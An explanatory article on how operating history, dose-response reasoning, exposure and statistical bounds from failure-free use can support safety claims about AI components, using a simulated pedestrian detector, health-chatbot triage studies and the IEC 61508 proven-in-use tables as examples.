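# What evidence supports a claim that an AI component is safe: operating history, dose-response data and exposure

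## What a claim that an AI component is safe has to say

Manufacturers and regulators use several kinds of evidence to support a claim that a product is safe. A food company may point to decades of use without known harm. A toxicologist may measure how harm varies with the amount of a substance that reaches the body. A manufacturer may argue that few people come into contact with the product, or that they do so only briefly. Engineers and regulators now want to know how well the same kinds of evidence can support safety claims about AI components. An AI component is a trained model, together with the software that runs it, that does one job inside a larger product or service. Examples are the part of a car that detects pedestrians in camera images and the large language model (a system that learns from text to produce text) behind a health advice service.

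The bare sentence "this component is safe" gives such evidence nothing to work on. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote model safety arguments for the British defence laboratory Dstl, treat "the system is adequately safe" as too vague for evidence to support or refute directly. According to Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, a safety claim has meaning only for a stated system, a stated role within it, an environment and a set of hazards. A claim that data can test needs these parts:

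- The component and its version, including its settings.
- The use and the operating profile, which is the range of situations the component meets and how often it meets each.
- The harm, and the failure that could lead to it. A failure is an output or omission that breaks the component's safety requirement, whether or not harm follows.
- The tolerated rate, per mile, per image or per consultation.
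- The comparator, meaning the person, product or practice against which to judge that rate.
- The confidence, meaning how strongly the data exclude a failure rate above the tolerated one.

### A claim about a pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full safety argument for the detector in SMIRK, a system that brakes a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its makers warn against putting it in a real vehicle. They released the model, the data and the requirements, which makes SMIRK a good example.

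The detector is a neural network that marks pedestrians in an image and gives each mark a score. SMIRK accepts a mark when the score passes 0.448, a threshold that Borg and colleagues chose to hold false alarms to one per thousand images. A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms but more missed pedestrians. Changing the threshold changes the component's safety even if the network isn't retrained, so the version has to include the settings.

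The detector is intended only for a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, at speeds of at most 70 km/h, with no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian. The two failures that matter are missing a pedestrian and reporting one where there is none, which makes the car brake unnecessarily. Borg and colleagues allow the detector to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and to raise at most 0.1 false alarms per hundred images within 80 metres.

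A 7% miss rate is less alarming than it sounds because the detector has many chances to spot a pedestrian. The camera delivers ten images a second, and a car at 70 km/h takes about two and a half seconds to cover 50 metres, which gives the detector about 25 images. The danger depends on whether the misses are isolated or consecutive, so a further requirement covers sequences. In 99% of runs of five consecutive images, the detector must miss a pedestrian within 80 metres no more than once. This requirement is stricter than the 7% limit, because misses scattered at random at that rate would satisfy it in only about 96% of runs.

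Borg and colleagues adapted these limits from earlier published work and checked the main accuracy figure in their own tests. Paterson and colleagues use stop signs to show how a developer could instead derive a limit from a comparator, a careful and competent driver. The developer estimates how many signs that driver would miss per 1,000 miles and how many signs the car will pass in that distance. If the driver would miss one sign and the car would pass fifty (invented figures), the car could miss 2% of signs. The developer then uses the frame rate and the rule for combining frames to convert this into a requirement on single images. In their example, the detector must find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, and false reports of a sign must occur in less than 1% of frames.

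With a comparator and a confidence level added, the claim for the pedestrian detector might read: "The 2022 version of SMIRK, with the threshold at 0.448, on the roads described and with a human driver at the wheel, recognises a pedestrian too late in at most one encounter in 1,000. This is no worse than a careful driver, and the tests support the claim with 95% confidence." The one in 1,000 and the 95% are illustrative, and someone has to choose the actual values before testing starts.

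### A claim about a health chatbot

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that answers the public's questions about symptoms. One harm that a safety claim for it should name is that a person with an emergency stays at home. The failure that could cause this is under-triage, meaning advice to seek less urgent care than the condition requires. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the service on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend downplayed the symptoms. In 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the service advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

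The 52% under-triage rate comes from 64 responses about only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The service under-triaged 28 of the 32 asthma responses and 5 of the 32 diabetic ones. It under-triaged none of the 128 responses about four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, and including those lowers the overall rate to 17%. Neither figure is the rate among actual users, which depends on the operating profile, meaning how many users ask the chatbot about asthma, how many about a stroke, and so on. The 64 responses are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because sixteen variants of one case provide less information about emergencies in general than sixteen different cases would.

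A claim about triage also has to specify what counts as a failure and what form the question and answer take. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave six other models the same four emergency write-ups. Under-triage was 17% when the models had to pick one of four letters under the original test's instructions. It was 50% when the case came in a patient's own words and the model answered freely, and 21% when the patient's words came with a demand for a single letter. In all the free-text failures, the model advised being seen the same day, which the graders had to place in the 24-to-48-hour class. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that a forced choice hides hedged advice, but they still consider their test lenient because real users leave symptoms out and misapply the answers they get. Neither study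 tested the models with real patients, so the dispute remains open.

A complete claim could be that, with 95% confidence, ChatGPT Health leads at most 2 in 100 people with an emergency to delay care, no more than a web search would. The claim would apply to the version OpenAI served in a named month, and to adults who describe their own symptoms and act without a clinician. The figures are again illustrative.

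A trial in 16 Kenyan primary care facilities comes closer to a full safety claim than either triage study. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* concludes that assistance from a language model "was safe", and it specifies the users (clinical officers), the harm (treatment failure within 14 days) and the comparator (the same record system without the model). Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the control group. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure in the assisted group were 0.77 times those in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase. The result applies to a tool whose output a trained person reads first, and cannot be assumed to hold for one that patients consult alone.

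### Hazard, exposure, dose and risk

Risk assessors distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which everyday speech uses interchangeably. *The Second Report on Harmonisation of Risk Assessment Procedures*, from the European Commission's Scientific Steering Committee, defines a hazard in its glossary as the potential to cause an adverse effect, and risk as the probability and severity of that effect after exposure under defined conditions. A detector that can overlook a child is a hazard even in a locked garage, and it carries risk once it is on a road with children nearby.

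Exposure is how many people or situations meet the component, how often and for how long. Dose is the measured amount or intensity of what each of them receives. The National Research Council's *Toxicological Effects of Methylmercury* (2000) distinguishes the administered dose, which the experimenter gives, from the absorbed dose, which gets past the skin, lungs or gut. A chatbot's advice can be divided in roughly the same way, into what appears on the screen and what the reader takes in and acts on.

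The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assesses chemicals, including pesticides, in four steps that the National Research Council set out in 1983. Hazard identification determines whether something can cause harm, and under what circumstances. Dose-response assessment measures how the likelihood and severity of harm change with the dose. Exposure assessment, as EPA's *Human Health Risk Assessment* describes it, covers the frequency, timing and levels of contact. Risk characterisation combines the three and assesses how well the data support the result.

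The steps apply fairly easily to the car. The hazards are missed pedestrians and ghost braking. For a missed pedestrian, the dose is the impact speed, and the response is the chance of death or serious injury at that speed. Late braking therefore still reduces that risk, and Borg and colleagues include slowing a collision among SMIRK's purposes. Exposure is the number of pedestrians who step into the car's path per thousand miles.

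The chatbot is harder to assess. Its hazards are easy enough to identify, and exposure is in principle a count of consultations by people who have an emergency. The dose is harder to define, because it could be minutes of use, the number of conversations or the strength of a reassuring answer, and each would give a different curve. Failures are also much more common than recorded harm. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviews studies in which under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, though the lowest figure may reflect a definition that counted only harmful cases. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event attributed to AI triage, but this is weak evidence that such events are rare, because some of the studies examined only a few hundred assessments.

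### The component and the system around it

How dangerous a detector is depends on the checks around it. In SMIRK, the software sends a camera image to the detector only when the radar has found an object that the car will hit within four seconds. If the detector sees a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks. If the detector ran continuously at the permitted rate of one false alarm per thousand images, and nothing checked it, the car would brake for a nonexistent pedestrian about every 100 seconds. With the radar in place, the same detector at the same rate can cause needless braking only when there is a real object in the car's path.

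These checks all prevent needless braking, but each one can also reject a real pedestrian. If the radar doesn't detect someone, the detector never gets the image. The protection against a missed pedestrian is the driver, who can still brake, so Borg and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as highly controllable and needless braking as hardly controllable. Without a driver, a detector with the same error rate is much more dangerous.

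The software around a language model has similar effects. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports a high-risk error rate of 12.0% when models answered medical questions unaided. The rate was 2.6% when they received clean, relevant evidence with the question, and 9.6% when they used an ordinary retrieval system, which searches a document collection and passes on what it finds. A developer who tested with hand-picked evidence and then shipped the retrieval system would understate the error rate by a factor of nearly four.

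The user is part of the system as well. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to judge. Some had the help of a language model, and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Working alone from the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used those models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and did worse than the control group. Part of the gap arose because users left out symptoms. The models also mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but many users did not include it in their answer. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old. Newer ones may draw out the missing symptoms better, but a test of the model alone would not show whether they do.

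### The safety case and its evidence

Engineers set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil and rail industries adopted it after their own disasters. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft showed that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise, and Habli and colleagues concede that industries have adopted safety cases because they look sensible, without robust evidence that they work.

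Bloomfield and colleagues describe the claims in a safety case as assertions about a property of the system, the evidence as the facts that support those assertions, and the arguments as the rules that link the evidence to the claims. "The detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres" is a claim, and a table of test results is evidence. The argument has to explain why results from a simulator should hold on a road, and this is usually the step a reviewer should question. Bloomfield and colleagues ask safety case writers to write down such reasons for doubt, which they call defeaters, and answer them in the case.

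The evidence comes in three main kinds. Development evidence shows how engineers built and tested the component. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues generated 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, and kept a child, a businesswoman and a construction worker out of the training data so that the final test would use unfamiliar figures. Such evidence is available before anyone is at risk, but it covers only the situations the developers thought of. Borg and colleagues used cones, cubes and other simple shapes as the non-pedestrian objects, which they name as a weakness.

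An operating history records a component's real use, including situations that nobody planned, and the failures and harms that occurred. Supporting a claim about a rare harm takes a very large amount of failure-free use, and the record describes the version that was running at the time. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, point out that the owner of a product built on another company's language model may not control version changes or even hear about them.

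Dose-response evidence comes from deliberately varying the dose and measuring the effect. Toxicologists use it to calculate exposure limits. It shows how severely a given dose harms a person, but not how often a component will deliver that dose.

For the car, a simplified estimate of risk needs all three:

serious injuries per mile = (pedestrians in the car's path per mile) × (chance that the system fails to stop in time) × (chance of serious injury at the resulting speed)

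Records from the road supply the first factor. Tests give an initial estimate of the second, but only driving on real roads can confirm it. Crash data that relate injury to impact speed supply the third.

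## How much failure-free use supports how strong a claim

A pedestrian detector that has never missed anyone may be very good, or it may have encountered very few pedestrians. An operating history can distinguish between these possibilities only if it shows how much the detector was used. A short calculation from that amount gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with seeing no failures.

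### Zero failures, and a few

Suppose a component fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, and what happens in one hour does not affect the next. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. The chance of no failure in t hours is then e^(−λt). A component that fails once in 1,000 hours on average has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 hours without a failure and a 5% chance of completing 3,000.

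To turn a clean record into a bound, an assessor runs the calculation backwards and looks for the rate at which so clean a record would have been only 5% likely:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, which gives λ = ln(20)/t ≈ 3.0/t

If the failure rate were higher than 3.0/t, the component would have been more than 95% likely to fail at least once in t hours. So 3.0/t is the 95% confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with t failure-free hours. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives the 99% bound, 4.6/t. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) give engineers the same result as a rule in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. Supporting a claimed failure probability of 10^−x per hour takes 3 × 10^x failure-free hours at 95% confidence, or 4.6 × 10^x at 99%. The engineering standard IEC 61508 uses these multiples in its table of required hours.

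A record that includes a failure still supports a bound on the failure rate λ, but a higher one. The chance of at most one failure in t hours is e^(−λt) × (1 + λt), and the chance of at most two is e^(−λt) × (1 + λt + (λt)²/2). Setting each expression to 0.05 and solving for λ gives a bound of 4.74/t after one failure and 6.30/t after two.

| Failures in t hours | 95% bound | 99% bound | Encounters needed to support "1 in 1,000" at 95% |
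|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/t | 4.61/t | 2,996 |
| 1 | 4.74/t | 6.64/t | 4,744 |
| 2 | 6.30/t | 8.41/t | 6,296 |

The last column applies the bounds to the illustrative claim that SMIRK, the simulated braking system, recognises a pedestrian too late in at most one encounter in 1,000. It counts encounters instead of hours. If a test of 3,000 encounters produces one late recognition, the bound is 4.74/3,000, or about one in 630, so the test does not support the claim. The bound is much higher than the observed rate of one in 3,000 because a single event gives only a rough estimate of the true rate.

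The tester has to fix the length of the test beforehand. Someone who plans 2,996 encounters, but extends the test to 4,744 after one failure and to 6,296 after two, will pass a component whose failure rate is exactly at the limit about 9% of the time, instead of 5%. Failing a good component is also a common error. A detector with one late recognition in 2,000 encounters is twice as good as the claim requires, but has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without one. A failed test of this kind often means that the test was too short to show that the component is good.

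The 95% figure means that a component worse than the limit would have passed the test at most one time in 20. The probability that this component meets the limit is a different quantity, because it also depends on how likely the component was to meet the limit before the test began. Ladkin and Littlewood nonetheless describe the 95% as that probability.

### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation has the best-known target for critical systems, fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why the target is so low. At that rate, one such system has about a one-in-ten chance of failing catastrophically in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year life, and each aircraft is likely to have many critical systems.

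By the 3.0/t rule, supporting this target requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years of continuous running for one copy. The one-in-ten figure implies that the whole fleet flies roughly 100 million hours in its 30 years. Even if the fleet flew all those hours without a failure, the bound would still be 30 times the target when the aircraft were retired.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a system that only just met this target would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing ten copies at once would shorten the wait to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would shorten it to 114 years, but they thought budgets would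 rarely allow more than ten. A test that stops at the first failure also gives a very unreliable verdict, so a reliable test would take even longer.

Developers usually repair each fault they find and test again, and statistical methods called reliability growth models extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied these models to published data from six experimental programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Extending that trend to the aviation target, they found that the developers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years of testing. For the other programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

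Faults that cause frequent failures show up early. Those that remain are harder to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from tests of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and it would take another long period of running to show that it hadn't.

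Testing faster than real time helps in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, it needs only 16 days of testing to reach the aviation target. A flight controller receives at least ten inputs a second, so testing it at that speed saves no time. Testers also have to check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

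Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the other end, and asked what a clean record implies about the future. They imagined an observer who starts out knowing nothing, and represented this by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability of a further t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Being 95% sure of the next 1,000 hours requires 19,000 failure-free hours, and an even chance of a billion more hours requires a billion failure-free hours.

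Littlewood and Strigini conceded that complete ignorance is unrealistic, so they gave the observer some earlier grounds for confidence. The requirement was now a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasted 1,000 hours. In one of their examples, a failure-free test raised the observer's estimate of that chance only from 46% to 50%.

Littlewood and Strigini then considered where strong initial confidence might come from. One possible source is the development method's record. If a method has met the target in all of n earlier projects, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which leaves one chance in 12 that the next product misses the target, and few methods have even ten confirmed successes at this level. Mathematical proof is another possible source, but proofs can contain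 mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. They concluded that the obstacle is a shortage of evidence, which better statistics would not remove. One remedy is to design the larger system to tolerate less reliable software. Under British nuclear guidance at the time, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

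### What earlier evidence can add

Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine a test record with what was known before the test. It starts from a prior, a distribution that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then gives more weight to the rates that make the observed record more likely. But nobody can justify a complete distribution. An engineer may have grounds for being 90% sure that the rate is below some figure, but not for the exact shape of the distribution. When the test produces few failures or none, the result depends heavily on that shape.

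Conservative Bayesian inference does not require the assessor to choose the shape of the prior. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method uses the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the lowest confidence in the claim. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to autonomous cars. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. By the ordinary 3.0/t calculation, a developer needs 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is no higher.

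Zhao and colleagues suppose that, before road testing starts, the assessor is 90% confident that the car has met its engineering goal of being 100 times safer than a human driver. They also suppose the assessor is certain that no car can average fewer than one fatality per 10^15 miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail however good the software is.

The least favourable prior that fits these beliefs has only two points. It places the 90% exactly at the goal, the worst rate that the belief allows. It places the remaining 10% just above the human rate, so that the car misses the claim by the smallest possible margin. At that rate a long clean record is less surprising than it would be for a much more dangerous car, so the record does the least to rule it out. With ε for the goal, p for the human rate and n for the miles driven without a fatality, the confidence that the car is at least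 as safe as a human is then, to a close approximation,

0.9e^(−εn) / (0.9e^(−εn) + 0.1e^(−pn))

After 69 million miles, the term for the good car has fallen only from 0.9 to 0.893, while the term for the bad one has fallen from 0.1 to 0.047. The confidence that the car is good is therefore 0.893/(0.893 + 0.047), or 95%. The earlier evidence cuts the required distance to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

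However, the assessor was already 90% confident before the 69 million miles, which raised that confidence only to 95%. An assessor who started at 95% could make the same claim without any driving. With only 10% initial confidence that the car meets its goal, the conservative method requires 476 million miles, far more than the ordinary calculation. By the formula, the two methods require the same mileage when initial confidence is just under 50%, and below that the conservative method requires more.

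A fatality changes the result sharply. Zhao and colleagues took a stricter claim, 4.12 fatalities per billion miles, and supposed that one fatality had occurred. The one-failure bound of 4.74/t then requires 1.15 billion miles, and the conservative method with the 90% prior requires 3.88 billion. The least favourable prior places the 90% probability at the lowest rate the assessor's beliefs allow, one fatality per 10^15 miles. A car with that rate would be very unlikely to have had a fatality, so the one that occurred is strong evidence against the assessor's optimism.

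The method also never supports a rate better than the engineering goal, however many failure-free miles the car drives, because the assessor gave no reason to believe the rate is better than that.

The argument therefore depends on how the initial 90% confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional means. They would base the initial confidence on how many similar systems, verified in similar ways, later turned out to be free of safety faults. They admit that how to justify beliefs strong enough for the safety levels now wanted from autonomous cars "requires investigation".

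The method is easier to use when the target is modest. SMIRK's target is at most one late recognition in 1,000 encounters. An assessor who was already 90% confident that SMIRK met a stricter goal of one in 10,000 would need about 830 failure-free encounters to support the 1-in-1,000 target, instead of 3,000. Tests with unfamiliar pedestrian figures, like SMIRK's, could contribute to that confidence, but someone would still have to justify the 90% figure.

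### The conditions behind the calculation

All these results, Bayesian or not, rest on the same description of how failures occur. Ladkin and Littlewood list the conditions that an assessor must establish before using it, and the main ones are these:

- **The operating profile stays the same.** The component must meet the same situations, in the same proportions, in future use as in the record.
- **The trials are independent.** The outcome of one trial must not depend on earlier ones. SMIRK's camera takes about 25 images of a single pedestrian, but if the detector misses the first it may well miss the rest, so the trial is the encounter and not the image. Ladkin and Littlewood treat everything that software receives between one reset and the next as a single input. For a chatbot that remembers what a user wrote earlier, this would make the whole conversation one trial.
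- **The version does not change.** Daniels and Tudor, whose wider objections come below, point out that 10,000 hours without a failure is much better evidence than 10,000 hours with ten failures and ten repairs, even if neither version has a known fault at the end.
- **The record contains every failure.** If users notice and report only a tenth of the failures, a record that shows none supports a bound of 30/t instead of 3.0/t. A person whom a chatbot wrongly reassures may never connect the later harm with the advice, so an empty complaints file says little.

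Ladkin and Littlewood also require the software to be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Many language models generate text partly at random and would not qualify. But the calculation doesn't need this condition, because the overall chance of failure is still constant if the random choices are independent from one trial to the next.

Zhao and colleagues accept that real driving meets the conditions only approximately. They defend a constant rate as a first approximation, arguing that a fixed safety subsystem may keep the car's overall rate steady while developers retrain the rest. They also offer an extension for carrying evidence over to a new version or city, but it requires the assessor to justify further beliefs.

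### Whether software has a failure rate

Some engineers reject the whole approach for most software. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that software has nothing like corrosion or metal fatigue. It either contains a fault or doesn't, so in their view its reliability is either one or zero. They cite the warning in DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, that developing software to one of its levels does not give that software a failure rate. In an earlier mailing-list post, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Tudor wanted the subject removed from the standard under discussion, or at least a disclaimer that not everyone considers the approach viable.

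Their two main examples are counterexamples to the assumption that the chance of failure is the same on every run. In one, a program adds one to a counter each time it runs, and the counter's maximum is 65,535. The program works 65,535 times, but on the next run the counter returns to zero and the output is wrong. In the other, a program cannot handle 29 February. If it is started on 1 March 2016, it runs perfectly for 35,040 hours, through 28 February 2020, and fails the next day.

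Ladkin and Littlewood had already set out the case for failure rates. They agree that a program that fails on an input will always fail on that input, but it is uncertain when such an input will arrive. Suppose a detector misses every pedestrian with an open umbrella, and one pedestrian in 2,000 carries one. The detector then fails in one encounter in 2,000, although nothing inside it is random. Its failure rate depends on both the detector and the street where it is used.

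This defence is severely limited, because if the rate depends on the mix of inputs, a past rate applies to future use only when the mix is the same. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that it be identical, "not merely similar". They describe software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The supplier's records contain no example of that combination, but a customer whose equipment occasionally produces it will see the software fail repeatedly, even though the customer's inputs differ from the recorded ones only in that combination.

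They apply the same standard to a customer who has 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system. Each run, from start-up to shutdown, is one enormous input that will probably never recur. They say it "remains a mystery" how anyone could show that future runs will follow the same distribution. So two of the method's leading defenders rule it out for much of the software people would like to use it on.

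Two papers reply directly to Daniels and Tudor's examples. In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) argues that the counter program breaks the independence condition, because earlier runs determine whether the next one fails, and that the leap day lies outside the observed operating profile. In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) call the failure to sample the relevant dates a textbook mistake, which they see as a reason to use the method properly rather than abandon it.

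After 65,535 correct runs, the 3.0/t rule gives a 95% bound of one failure in about 21,900 runs. The program's long-run rate is one in 65,536, which is within the bound. The calculation is right about the average but useless for predicting the next run. The same is true of a single copy of the leap-day program, where the bound is one failure in 11,700 hours and the program fails about once in 35,000 hours.

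When many copies run at once, a failure triggered by the date makes the bound itself wrong. If 10,000 copies run for the same four years without failing, they accumulate 350 million failure-free hours, and the bound falls to one failure in 117 million hours. Each copy still fails once in 35,000 hours, and they all fail on the same day. Daniels and Tudor make a related objection when they deny that a million copies running for an hour are equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. Ladkin sees no relevant difference, provided that each run is a proper independent trial. His conditions exclude this case, because copies that run through the same dates aren't independent. But an assessor can apply those conditions only by knowing that the date matters.

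Assessors don't always know such things. Ladkin describes an experiment in the North Sea in which a team jammed satellite navigation signals and a ship's radar stopped working. The radar's manufacturer said that it didn't use those signals, but one small component took its timing from them. The problem is likely to be worse for a trained network, because training, rather than an engineer, determines which features of an image affect the output.

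The two camps agree on more than their language suggests. Both hold that no test before release can demonstrate the billion-hour target, and both reject looking up a number of hours in a table and declaring the software fit. Daniels and Tudor allow that a constant failure probability may be reasonable for a simple interlock that keeps no memory of earlier runs. The other side's standard example is similar, a reactor protection system that acts rarely and, in the form Ladkin describes, resets completely after each use. The main protection software at the British nuclear power station Sizewell B was allowed to fail on up to one demand in 1,000 because a separate hard-wired system backed it up. Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated with high confidence that the software met this limit. By the rule above, that takes 3,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence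 or 4,600 at 99%.

Daniels and Tudor still disagree with Littlewood and Strigini about how much software lies between the interlock and the airliner, and about what should support a safety claim when statistics cannot. Daniels and Tudor would rely on disciplined development and on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software against its requirements. Tudor's company, D-RisQ, sells a tool for this. They point to nearly 30 years in which no airliner was lost in passenger service because software developed under the DO-178 guidance failed to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is a loose statistical argument. To make it properly, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that the systems achieved the target and that they did so because developers followed the guidance.

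The aviation record also depends on what counts as a failure. Daniels and Tudor note that the flight-control software in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes met its requirements, and that the requirements were unsafe. If only departures from the specification count as failures, neither crash involved a software failure.

For AI components, proof is a much weaker alternative to operating evidence. Nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like. Zhao and colleagues observe that engineers still cannot prove a learned function correct, despite intense research, and expect assessors of such systems to rely more on operating evidence than assessors of conventional software do.

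## What engineering standards require of an operating history

Several engineering standards let a developer offer an operating history in place of some of the evidence that a well-documented development project would produce. Engineers call this argument "proven in use", and much of the demand for it comes from companies with old equipment. In a 2016 talk about his work with Littlewood, Ladkin described suppliers whose products had run reliably for years but whose paperwork predated today's stricter documentation rules. He asked his audience to imagine riding in a mine lift with software-controlled safety systems. In one version, an engineer says that the software has run for fifteen years without failing. In the other, the engineer says that the old software had the same record but lacked the documents to qualify it, so the company rewrote all of it with perfect documentation, and this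 is the new software's first trip.

The standards differ in how much those fifteen years count for, and in what the first engineer would have to show about them.

### IEC 61508 and its table of hours

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and individual industries base their own standards on it. It deals with safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Each function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and each level is a band of tolerated failure rates. The band limits the probability of failure per demand for a function that rarely acts, and the number of dangerous failures per hour for one that acts often or continuously. There is no level 0, as *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out, so even the least critical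 safety function must have fewer than one dangerous failure per ten demands, or per 100,000 hours.

Software is assigned the same level as the function it helps to perform. Each level comes with a reliability figure, but the standard doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that the software reaches it, which Ladkin and Littlewood find odd. The standard instead recommends development methods for each level. Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases in which a developer has demonstrated to an assessor's satisfaction that the software reaches the figure.

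Annex D of Part 7 offers a way to do so for software that already exists. It is guidance, not a requirement, and its core is a table of failure-free use. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009) reprints the 2000 edition in full:

| Level | Failures per demand | Failure-free demands needed at 95% (99%) | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed at 95% (99%) |
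|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 (460) | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million (4.6 million) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 (4,600) | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million (46 million) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 (46,000) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million (460 million) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 (460,000) | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion (4.6 billion) |

The zero-failure calculation gives the required operating hours by dividing 3.0 (for 95% confidence) or 4.6 (for 99%) by the failure rate at the lower, stricter edge of each band. A thousand copies running day and night would accumulate the hours needed for 95% confidence in about four months for SIL 1 and 342 years for SIL 4.

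Ladkin and Littlewood's version of the table matches hours to the upper edge of each band, so every figure is a tenth of the one in the annex. Their table requires 30 million hours for SIL 3, so their example of a customer with 100 million failure-free operating-system hours has "way more than required". The same record is only a third of what the annex requires. Statistically, the upper edge is enough to place a component inside the band. The annex gives no reason for using the stricter lower edge, but its worked examples use it too, so the tenfold margin is not a mistake in the table.

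The other discrepancy looks like a misprint. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the table from the 2010 edition with 4.6 × 10⁵ hours for SIL 1 at 99% confidence and 3 × 10⁶ hours at 95%. Higher confidence requires more hours, and the 2000 text gives 4.6 × 10⁶ hours at 99%.

Under the annex, these figures apply only if the software version is identical to the one with the operating history, the operating profile is similar, and there is an effective system for reporting and documenting failures. The statistical prerequisites on the following pages are stricter and require the distribution of inputs to be equal to the one in operation. The mathematics depends on this stricter condition, but a developer who reads only the page with the table will miss it.

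In one of the annex's examples, a program has run at least 7.5 million times at several sites, but the assessor estimates that only one run in 100 meets these conditions, which leaves 75,000. The assessor also estimates that 4,000 different runs would exercise everything the program does. If so, the chance that the 75,000 runs missed at least one of those 4,000 is about 3 in 100,000. This calculation requires a count of the different things the program does, and nobody can produce such a count for a neural network that interprets camera images.

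The annex describes its approach as particularly appropriate for operating systems, compilers and other system software. Ladkin calls that sentence "woefully misleading", which fits the doubts he and Littlewood raised about operating-system records. He also complains that the annex confuses the statistical model for separate demands with the one for continuous running, and that its text hadn't changed since 1997.

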